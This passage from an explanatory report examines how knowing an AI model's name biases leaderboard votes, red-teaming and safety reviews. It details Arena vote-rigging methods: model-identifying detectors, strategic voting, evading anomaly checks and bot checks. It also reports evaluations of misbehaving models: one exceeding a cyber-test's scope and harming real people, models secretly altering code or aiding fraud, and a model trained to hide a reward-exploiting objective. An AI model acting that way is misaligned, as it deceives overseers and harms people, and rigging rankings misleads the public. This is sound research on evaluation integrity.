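Respondents said whether they would share their feelings with each assistant, whether it handled complex tasks well, and whether their friends and colleagues thought highly of it, but they saw no answers from either model. A person can favour DeepSeek on all of these questions and still choose ChatGPT's answer in a side-by-side comparison. Stated trust was also a poor predictor of persuasion in the experiment with national labels, and of which text people chose in Zhou, Hoda and Ling's comparison of medical summaries.

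The survey suggests that if researchers showed Chinese readers identical answers labelled DeepSeek, ChatGPT or with no name, readers with high trust in their government might favour the DeepSeek label, especially on questions that call for sympathy, while the rest might show little preference. A single label term b for all voters would then misstate the label's effect for most of them.

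## Identifying anonymous models and manipulating leaderboard votes

Hiding a model's name works only if voters can't identify the model from its answer. Someone who can might rig an arena's ranking by repeatedly voting for the same model. An honest voter might also recognise a favourite and unintentionally judge it more kindly. Researchers have studied rigging in detail, though almost entirely by simulating it on past votes. They know much less about what happens when honest voters recognise a model.

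### How an answer reveals its author

The easiest way to identify a model is to ask it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tried five such questions. "Who are you?" got the name of the model or its developer more than 90 per cent of the time for each of the seven models they list. Wording mattered a great deal. "How should I refer to you as an AI?" worked every time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models usually gave only a family name, such as Llama, so asking doesn't reliably distinguish two versions from the same company.

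Arena discards votes from conversations in which such a name appears. Because the filter looks for words, it would discard a vote from a conversation containing an innocent question about the history of OpenAI, while a user might evade it by asking the model to give its name in an encoded form. It also cannot detect a style signature, which is spread across the whole answer.

To find out how easily a program can learn these signatures, Huang, Nasr and colleagues collected answers from 22 models to eight kinds of prompt, including everyday chat, mathematics and coding. Each kind had 200 prompts, and each model answered each prompt 50 times. For each prompt and target model, they trained a separate simple classifier to tell the target's answers from a mixture of the other models' answers, using only how often each word appeared. They then tested it on answers left out of the training, half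 of them from the target, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

On English chat, the classifiers identified the seven listed models correctly 92 to 96 per cent of the time. Using only the number of words in an answer gave 67 to 78 per cent accuracy. Models were easier to identify from answers about mathematics and coding, or in languages other than English, and with well-chosen prompts accuracy passed 95 per cent for most models. However, the classifiers had a large advantage over an ordinary voter, because they had been trained on dozens of answers to the same prompt.

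A developer that wants to promote its own model can identify it even more easily. It can log everything the model writes and search the log for the answer that Arena displays, or train the model to respond to a secret prompt in a recognisable way. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) tested a method that checks whether the target model assigns a high probability to each fragment of an answer at the point where it appears. With three small open models as targets, the method recognised 91 to 100 per cent of the target's answers and correctly rejected 87 to 90 per cent of the rest.

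### Why one useful vote takes many prompts

An attacker who can recognise a model must still wait for it to appear, because Arena chooses which models to show. Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated this attack on 1.7 million past votes. Their simulated attacker enters a prompt, runs a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time, votes if the detector finds the target and otherwise moves on. The researchers counted every prompt as an interaction, whether or not the attacker voted.

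| Simulated move | Votes the model already had | Attacker's votes | Attacker's interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 2nd | 77,509 | 903 | 60,000 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 128th | 2,443 | 126 | 10,000 |

The last two columns differ so much because each battle uses only two of the 129 models in the data. Any one model therefore appears in about one battle in 65, so casting 696 votes for it takes about 45,000 interactions. The vote count measures how much manipulation a ranking can withstand, but an attacker has to hide the traffic from all the interactions.

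According to the paper, moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Most of its results fit that, but pushing GPT-4o down from third to fourth took more than three times as many. GPT-4o already had many votes, which makes a score harder to shift. The gap to the next model also matters, because very few votes separate models that are nearly tied. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an MIT and IBM analysis in which removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the model in first place. The researchers could pick those two votes with hindsight, which an attacker can't do, but the result shows that first place may depend on very few votes.

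The simulation probably understates the number of votes a real attacker would cast. A detector with a 5 per cent false positive rate should wrongly identify the target in at least 5 per cent of the battles it isn't in, which is more than three times as often as the target appears. Yet in most of the results, the attacker votes in only about 1.5 per cent of interactions, so the vote counts seem to leave out these false positives. In practice, the attacker would cast many votes for other models by mistake, which would do little for the target.

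In another respect, the simulation may overestimate how many prompts an attacker needs, because it assumes that every model is equally likely to appear. Arena shows new models more often so that they collect votes quickly. When Zhao and colleagues ran 100 battles on the live site in October 2024, two models from the Yi-Lightning family together produced a fifth of the answers, two days before their release. If the two appeared equally often, each was in about one battle in five, and at that rate 696 votes would take about 3,500 prompts instead of 45,000. A hundred battles are too few for a precise estimate, but rigging a model's score clearly takes the fewest prompts during its first days on the site.

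### Votes in battles between other models

An attacker can raise a target model's rank by voting on comparisons that don't include it. Arena fits all the Bradley-Terry scores together, so a vote on any pair can change the order of other models. For example, if the target ranks just below a rival, a vote for a third model over the rival lowers the rival's score and can move the target above it.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on this principle. In each battle, the attacker picks whichever vote most improves the target model's position. With 20,000 new votes and the models' names known, this raised a set of mostly small models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own battles. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their 20,000 votes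 correspond to the interactions in the earlier simulation. They also state that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, which is most plausible low in the table, where models have few votes and small gaps between them.

This attack needs a classifier that can identify every model, which is harder than recognising one. The classifier chose among 25 models and was right about 79 per cent of the time on prompts it had not trained on. On answers from Arena itself, it named the right model for at least 22 out of 30 in every test. In a more realistic simulation, with this imperfect classifier and other people voting at the same time, four target models rose by about five places on average if the attacker had the full voting history. They rose by about three places if the attacker had only the public scores. An attacker who voted only in the target's battles raised it by just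 under two places on average, even with perfect recognition.

### Detectors trained on near-copies

Word-count classifiers work best when trained on the exact prompt the attacker will use. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) wanted a detector that would recognise one target model whatever the prompt. Training it on answers from obviously different models would teach it only the obvious differences, so they created harder examples.

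They first trained a small model to imitate the target's answers, then blended its new weights with its original ones. A blend that is three quarters imitator writes more like the target than one that is half imitator. The detector learned to score the target's real answer above the blend's answer, and the blend's answer above one from another model. It trained on the weaker imitation first, then on the stronger one. The training used the Bradley-Terry formula that ranks models in an arena, except that an answer "won" by coming from the target instead of by pleasing a voter.

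For each test, the detector saw two answers to one prompt and had to pick the target's. Cho and Kim compared it with six other methods on prompts from Arena users and on Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions:

| Target and prompts | Word counts | Best of the six other methods | InterPol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena | 70.9% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o, Alpaca | 63.1% | 72.6% | 88.7% |
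| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Arena | 88.7% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alpaca | 79.8% | 82.8% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Arena | 85.1% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Alpaca | 76.7% | 82.5% | 98.2% |

Word counts fell well short of the 95 per cent in the earlier work, probably because the prompts were new to the classifier. Cho and Kim report that InterPol improved accuracy by an average of 32 per cent, but that is relative to the average of all six methods, two of which only measure length. Against the best of the six, the gain was 1 to 4 percentage points on Arena prompts and 12 to 16 on Alpaca. The detector was still right 88 to 99 per cent of the time when it saw the answers without the Arena prompts, so it was responding to how the target writes and not just to how well the answer suited the question.

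One of the two answers in each test came from the target model. The target is usually absent on Arena, so a detector there also has to avoid false alarms, which these tests don't measure directly.

In simulations on about 140,000 Arena votes released in July 2025, the better detector, InterPol, reduced the number of interactions an attacker needed by 19 per cent on average. The reduction was largest for models that started with low rankings. Moving Llama 4 Scout from 45th place to first took 64,700 interactions with InterPol, 70,600 with the next best detectors and 109,100 with one that only counted characters.

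Improving the voting strategy reduced the number of interactions an attacker needed more than improving the detector did. In those simulations, the attacker also voted against the three leading models whenever one of them appeared without the target. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth to first this way took 22,200 interactions, compared with 45,800 if the attacker voted only in o3's own battles. The attacker cast nearly twice as many votes with the broader strategy. Cho and Kim made this comparison only for o3. They also caution that their counts show relative risk and do not estimate how much effort an attack on the live site would take.

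### What the defences cost

An arena can't stop a determined attacker completely, but it can make the attack expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues, who included two of Arena's own researchers, wrote the cost as

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c(account) + N × c(action) + c(detector)

where N is the number of interactions and m is the most that one account can make. The brackets round the number of accounts up to a whole number. With no defences, one account is enough and each interaction costs almost nothing. The attacker then pays little more than the cost of training the detector, which they put at $440.

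Requiring users to log in with an email address, phone number or social media profile raises the price of an account for an attacker. Most honest users already have one of these, so they pay nothing, but people may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. A rate limit lowers m. If each account could enter 100 prompts, the 45,000 interactions that took Gemini 1.5 Pro to first place would need 450 accounts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest the median number of prompts per user as one simple limit, but half of all honest users would exceed it.

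CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, force attackers to pay a solving service for every action. But they also slow down every honest voter, and they don't always work. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran 100 battles with a fully automated script that got past both of the bot checks Arena was using. They voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

Rejecting or down-weighting repeated prompts seems to be a much stronger defence against older detectors, which need a separate classifier for each prompt. At about $2.20 per classifier, 45,000 interactions would cost an attacker $99,000. Min and colleagues' classifier and InterPol both worked on new prompts, so an attacker who used either would avoid most of this cost.

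Arena can also look for accounts that vote strangely. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a test that calculates how probable an account's votes would be if an ordinary user had cast them, and flags the account if fewer than 1 per cent of simulated ordinary users look as unusual. This threshold also flags about one honest user in a hundred. The test catches attackers who vote at random in battles that don't involve their target, but misses those who follow the public ranking in those battles, because their votes look normal.

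Perturbed scores are meant to catch these more careful attackers. The arena adds random noise to the scores it publishes, so that anyone who bases votes on them votes slightly differently from the real public. More noise makes attackers easier to detect, but it also puts more models in the wrong place. The leading models' scores are so close that even a little noise would change their ranking.

Min and colleagues found other ways to evade these tests. When their attacker cast about a fifth of its votes as an ordinary user would, the share of attacks detected fell to about 20 per cent, and the target model lost less than 15 per cent of its gain. They also tried discarding any vote for a model whose chance of winning, based on existing scores, was below 30 per cent. The target still rose by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest filter. Such a filter would also discard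 honest votes for unexpected winners, which would make strong models look stronger than they are and keep underrated models from rising.

Disagreement with other voters is a poor sign of dishonesty. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and unlimited time. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Honest but arbitrary votes like these look much the same as careless ones. Careless votes can also distort rankings, though nobody knows what share of real votes they make up. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of a set of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones, two of three test models moved by five places, one up and one down. With 10 per cent hostile votes, all three rose by at least four places.

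### Evidence of real manipulation

In January 2025 Arena reported that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. It already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and was adding logins. In experiments since then, researchers have not documented a successful attack either. They measured how well programs recognise models and simulated the effect on rankings. Their automated battles on the live site show only that a script could vote.

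Betting gives people a financial motive to manipulate votes. According to DeFi Rate, a site that covers prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket will settle bets on the best AI model using Arena's text leaderboard on 31 December 2026. An anonymous forum user claimed to have made money on such bets by rigging votes with a script, but the post was later removed and the claim remains unconfirmed.

The clearest documented case of gaming Arena involved genuine votes for a model that the public could not download. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the publicly released version, and changed its rules.

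Outsiders can't easily judge how well Arena is protected in late 2026. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated 30 April 2026), covers how Arena samples and lists models but does not mention logins, CAPTCHAs or rate limits. In its FAQ, Arena invites people to submit as many prompts and votes as they like, though it may still limit how many it counts. Arena offers free accounts on its front page but doesn't state there whether voting requires one. Some secrecy makes sense, since an attacker who knows the thresholds can stay below them, but it also prevents outsiders from putting current numbers into the cost formula.

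### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated Arena itself using the simplest form of de-anonymization, asking models who they are. Unreleased models appear on Arena under codenames, which it keeps even after the vote. From January to March 2025, the researchers used a script to question the models in 5,864 battles. Asking about identity disqualified their votes, and as a further precaution they followed up with an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

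"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 64 private models to ten organisations but could not identify the makers of another 14, which had codenames such as "kiwi" and "pineapple". Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. These attributions rely on the models' own answers about who made them, which can name the wrong company, for instance if a developer trained its model on another company's outputs.

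Singh and colleagues alleged that Arena let a few favoured companies test many variants in private and publish only the best score. Every score is partly luck, so the best of several tends to overstate the model's strength. By a rough calculation, a score has a standard error of about 11 Elo points after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 22 points above its true strength on average. After 3,000 votes each, the excess would be about 13 points.

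*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports larger gains from its simulation, but the figures are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that the spread determined the result. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It also argued that a good benchmark should help a company find a variant that really is better.

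Both sides also cited an experiment on the live site, in which Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena answered that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. This is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only the higher of two scores for the same model gains from chance. Fresh votes after release correct for this advantage, and Arena's preliminary scores depend on them.

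Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could submit as many private models as its capacity allowed, and that its rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules, which LMArena published under its earlier name, did describe anonymous tests of unreleased models. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which suggests the rules had not been clear on the disputed point. The 2026 policy includes that statement.

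Singh and colleagues also objected that Google and OpenAI had each received, by their estimate, about a fifth of all the data from Arena's battles. When they trained a model on a mix containing 70 per cent Arena data, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters.

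Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers.

Codenames keep brand bias out of private tests, but they also hide from the public how many model variants a company has tested. Arena could publish that number for each released model without showing voters any names.

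### Voters who recognise a favourite

Honest voters who recognise a model are harder to deal with than an attacker. An attacker adds a limited number of votes from a limited number of accounts, and their influence fades as other people vote. Honest recognition occurs across all voters, so the bias remains however many votes Arena collects. Suppose two models are equally good, and 10 per cent of voters recognise one of them and always choose it. That model then wins 55 per cent of its battles against the other and appears to lead by 35 Elo points. If 5 per cent of voters do this, the lead is 17 points. These figures are illustrative, and real voters who recognise a model would probably favour it less consistently.

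None of the defences against attackers would stop a fan from favouring a familiar model, because a fan has one account, passes the CAPTCHA, writes original prompts and votes like everyone else in most battles. It is also not obvious that Arena should discard a fan's votes. Although the ranking should not reflect loyalty to a name, people may favour a familiar model because they like the way it writes, and the ranking should include that preference.

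The size of the problem depends on how often people recognise models, which the classifier results can't show. Experiments on telling human from AI writing suggest that skill varies widely. Zhu and colleagues' crowd workers did little better than guessing, while the language-technology researchers in Wang and colleagues' study were usually right. Naming one model among hundreds is a different and probably harder task. Heavy users might still recognise the few models they use every day, especially if a model has an obvious trait, such as GPT-4o's frequent use of emoji. Even crude cues carry some information. A classifier using only word counts comfortably beat chance, although it had data on how long each model's answers to that particular prompt tended to be.

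Arena found an advantage for models from the organisation whose model a user had just been chatting with. Users may have recognised these models, or may only have liked their style.

Voters may also mistake one model for another, as the people who thought Hunter Alpha was a DeepSeek model did. People are more likely to guess a name they know, so wrong guesses could bias the ranking, whereas guesses spread evenly over all models would mostly add noise. For example, a little-known model that happens to write like ChatGPT could gain votes from ChatGPT's admirers and lose votes from its critics, and both would be counted as opinions of the little-known model.

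## Model identity in red-teaming and safety reviews

Arena voters who recognise a favourite model may shift a ranking by a few places, but the same kind of bias in safety testing could leave a dangerous flaw undiscovered. Much of this testing is red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Reviewers then use the results, often alongside the developer's own account of its safeguards, to judge how much risk the model poses.

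### Where identity can enter a safety judgment

A model's identity can influence which attacks a tester tries. A tester who believes the model comes from a cautious company may skip crude attacks and start with elaborate ones, while someone who has broken an earlier version will probably start with the trick that worked last time. Both are sensible ways to look for flaws, but they test models differently, so the results don't show which model is safer.

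The tester also decides when to give up, which matters most for robust models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public competition in which 0.5 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, a tester who made n attempts would find at least one working attack with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n:

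| Attempts | Success rate of 0.5% | Success rate of 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 78% | over 99.9% |

If a company's reputation for safety led testers to stop after 100 attempts instead of 300, they would find nothing in the more robust model 61 per cent of the time instead of 22 per cent, and those results would seem to support the reputation. Stopping early would make almost no difference with the weaker model. These figures are simulated, and real attempts are not independent, because testers learn from their failures. Success rates per attempt depend less on effort than lists of flaws do. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

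In red-teaming, someone has to decide whether an answer was harmful. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) gives examples of questions that only people can answer, such as whether an output makes them uncomfortable. Written criteria also leave room for disagreement. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and applied evaluators from them to identical outputs. Some evaluators counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as harmful, while others counted only output that could plausibly cause harm. The choice of evaluator could change which model looked safer.

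Those evaluators disagreed because their criteria differed, not because of any name. But a human grader with no clear rule for a borderline answer may rely on the developer's reputation to decide. People's harm ratings can be unstable even without names. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 100-point swings between ratings of prompts that had the same dangerous content but different wording.

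Finally, a model's identity may affect how a reviewer interprets the results. In a test for made-up facts, OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models recognised their own uncertainty, but noted that the refusals made them less useful. Reviewers might emphasise the caution or the unhelpfulness depending on whether they trust Anthropic.

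In a later case involving more serious behaviour, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic would benefit from the training explanation, but the disagreement alone is not evidence of bias, since two careful teams can interpret the same transcripts differently.

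### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomised the model name or developer shown to red-teamers or harm raters. Any claim about how model identity affects safety judgments is therefore inferred from other rating tasks.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them with human testers, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, examples, incentives and the testers' expertise. The thirteen do not include whether testers know the model's name.

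Feffer and colleagues then simulated the effect of different instructions. They gave an AI attacker 45 versions of the instructions and had it launch 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Information given to testers can thus change how many flaws they find. But the result only weakly supports an effect of model names on human testers, because the attacker was a language model and the instructions changed the task itself, which a model's name does not.

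The closest studies of human raters compare human and AI authorship. Nahar and colleagues found that readers were more lenient towards fallacious comments they thought a person had written. A harm grader who trusts a developer might be similarly lenient towards its models. But Landrum and colleagues found almost no difference in credibility between ChatGPT and a fictional "AI nurse", so the difference between two developers' names could also be small. The direction of any bias is uncertain too, because a grader might hold a company that advertises its safety to a higher standard.

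Researchers could test whether a developer's name changes how red-teamers search for flaws by having them attack one model under randomly assigned names. Separate graders could then score the same transcripts under different names, which would show whether the name changes the grading.

### Red-teaming with the names hidden

Some organisers hide model names even though nobody has measured the bias this prevents. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic randomly assigned testers to models without telling them which. They held four-turn conversations and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Random assignment prevented them from choosing an easy target. Hiding the model's identity also protected their ratings, since a tester who knew a model was supposed to be hard to break might have counted a partial success as a full one.

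The largest early public test took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight developers whose models took part: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, the organisers anonymised the models. Participants chose their own challenges, submitted content they considered problematic, and earned points on a leaderboard.

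Participants could still have made informed guesses about whose model they were testing. Anyone who knew which companies were involved had only eight to choose from, and the models' style offered clues. Some participants may have asked the models who they were, which usually worked in the later tests by Huang, Nasr and colleagues. Resistance to attack was another clue, since CyberScoop reports that some models were easier to break than others and that NVIDIA's had more protections. A participant who met unusual resistance might have attributed it to the company they considered most cautious and treated the model as that company's.

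Organisers can't always hide information about a model from participants, as the 2024 DEF CON challenge shows. According to an account by one of the winners, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, participants had to find flaws that were missing from the model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model should do and where it falls short. They therefore had to read the developer's claims. Organisers could delete the company's name from the card, but the remaining details might still identify the model.

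Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, designed its website to spread attention across the models. The 464 participants attacked 13 models with indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Each participant saw the models under a different set of random names, listed alphabetically with the first selected by default, so the default model was effectively random across participants. The different names also made it harder to share tips, because "Model C" probably referred to different models for different people.

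Participants could switch between models at any time, so they could still concentrate on those they found weak. Most models nevertheless had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's number of attackers and its attack success rate. Similar numbers of attackers do not guarantee similar effort, however, because a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results and may have divided their time unevenly.

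Participants' opinions of a developer could have little effect on the scores. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and an AI judge scored the agent's final response against preset criteria, such as whether it concealed the attack. AI judges can have biases of their own.

Participants could still read the agents' responses, so a distinctive style might have identified some models. The competition is an example of careful practice, but it had no group that saw the real names, so it doesn't show how much difference hiding them made.

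Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a newer Gray Swan bug bounty in which people attack production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. These harnesses are harder to anonymise because a product's tools and interface can reveal who made it even when the website hides the name.

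Developers often report red-teaming results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. To interpret scores from human graders, readers need to know whether the graders could see which model had produced each answer. Feffer and colleagues found that published accounts of red-teaming don't always include even the testers' instructions, which are more basic. Some reprint them in full, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without describing them. If a system card doesn't mention blinding, readers should not assume the graders were blinded, since a developer's own staff will often know which model they are grading.

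### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, knowing whose models they were. OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. It warned that differences in access and its deep familiarity with its own models made an exact comparison difficult.

This familiarity affected the choice of attacks. In one test, models had to keep following a developer's instructions while a user pressed them to stop. Human red-teamers had found the prompts by working with specific OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them on Claude. Both Claude models did better than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI considered unsurprising because the prompts targeted weaknesses in its own models. Prompts developed against Claude might have reversed the order.

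The advantage would remain even if graders didn't know which model was which, so it is not a label effect. To remove it, each company would have to put equal effort into finding new attacks on both sets of models.

Automated grading caused a different problem in OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The test used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations of each, and the grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After staff read many of the apparent errors, OpenAI concluded that the grader's mistakes caused most of this gap.

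One prompt asked how a landlord could disguise discrimination against babies, old people and people with disabilities. Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, such as income and rental history, and the grader failed it. OpenAI considered this a grading error.

The correction helped a competitor, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. Anthropic in turn rated o3 as better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, according to VentureBeat. Names may still have influenced these results. Each company knew that its rival would read the findings, which may have encouraged generosity.

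The manual review may also have been one-sided. If OpenAI's staff read only answers the grader had marked as failures, they could find where it was too harsh but not where it was too lenient. A better check would have been to sample passes and failures from all six models, remove the model names, and ask people to grade the answers again.

Researchers linked to developers continue to test models under their real names. In work for the Anthropic Fellows programme, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues published case studies of simulations in which frontier models secretly changed code or helped users commit fraud. Their earlier report covered models from across the industry, including Claude.

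### Hiding the training history

An auditor can know who made a model without knowing what its developers trained it to do. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran what they called a blind auditing game, in which four teams looked for concerning behaviour in a model without knowing its hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit errors in the reward models used to train language models. They had also trained it to conceal this objective, because a model that revealed it when asked would be too easy to catch. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a later study of auditing methods.

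Hiding a model's name stops auditors from relying on its developer's reputation, and hiding its training history stops them from knowing in advance what they are meant to find. Had the teams known the objective, they could have searched for examples that confirmed it, and their success would have shown only that people who expected the behaviour could see it. The developer's name would have told them little about the objective, because researchers had implanted it for the experiment.

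Graders can score new anonymous transcripts indefinitely, but once a team learns the objective a model was secretly trained to pursue, it can't audit that model blind again. *AuditBench* gives this as one drawback of games with human auditors, along with the need to find available people.

The result is encouraging, but three successes among four teams would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent, even if the teams were interchangeable. Teams in an auditing game also have good reason to suspect that there is something to find. To measure false alarms, researchers would need to include models with no implanted objective, without telling the teams which ones they are.

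### Reviews that depend on knowing the developer

Some safety reviews can't be blind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is unlikely. The argument relies partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, on how Anthropic trained the current ones, and on its monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes. A reviewer who didn't know the developer couldn't check any of this. The report calls one model only "Model 2", but this hides little from a reviewer who knows who trained it and what safeguards surround it.

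In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so in this case detailed knowledge of the developer made the reviewers more critical.

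Such reviews depend on the developer's cooperation as well as on knowing who the developer is. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter its conclusions. For an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Hiding a name from the reviewers would not prevent this kind of influence.

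Reviewers can also use knowledge of earlier models to fill gaps in the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model a roughly "on-trend" advance, based partly on the test results and partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic. This use of the model's identity was reasonable, but a reviewer who expects a steady trend may be slow to notice a sudden jump.

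Bayes' rule shows how a reviewer can use background knowledge without counting it twice. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis before a test by the strength of the test's evidence. Suppose an audit catches hidden misalignment 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.4, whoever made the model. If the reviewer thought misalignment was 10 per cent likely in one developer's model and 2 per cent likely in another's, clean results lower those probabilities to about 4.3 and 0.8 per cent.

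The different starting points are legitimate if they reflect the developers' records. But a reviewer might assume, without checking, that the respected developer's audit is more sensitive, which would count the developer's reputation twice. The audit's sensitivity affects how much a clean result should lower the reviewer's estimate. If the audit catches only 20 per cent of cases, a clean result lowers a 10 per cent probability only to 8.2 per cent. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of its alignment assessment.

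These probabilities are invented, and nobody has reliable real ones. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Related questions are hard to settle even with direct access to a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations". The less conclusive the evidence is, the more the developer's reputation can influence a reviewer's verdict.

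Reviewers can still blind some of the work, especially the grading of transcripts. For example, someone outside the grading team could remove the names of the model and its developer from the transcripts of the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its test, then mix them with transcripts of other models that took the same test. Graders could record whether each model realised that its targets were real, whether it concealed anything, and how serious the harm was.

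The reviewers, who would know which model was being graded, would then combine these grades with what they know about the developer's safeguards. Graders might still recognise a model from its style, so the organisers would need to check how often they can guess it. The method also works only for questions that can be answered from a transcript. A transcript can't show whether a company's monitoring would have caught the model in time, because that depends on how the monitoring works.

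## Label effects in AI judges and in models trained on human ratings

Large safety tests produce more transcripts than people can read, so evaluators often use AI judges to grade them. OpenAI did this in its jailbreak tests of Claude, and Gray Swan did it for part of its competition. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe AI judging as standard practice. They add that AI judges that grade against a list of criteria now also supply rewards for training new models.

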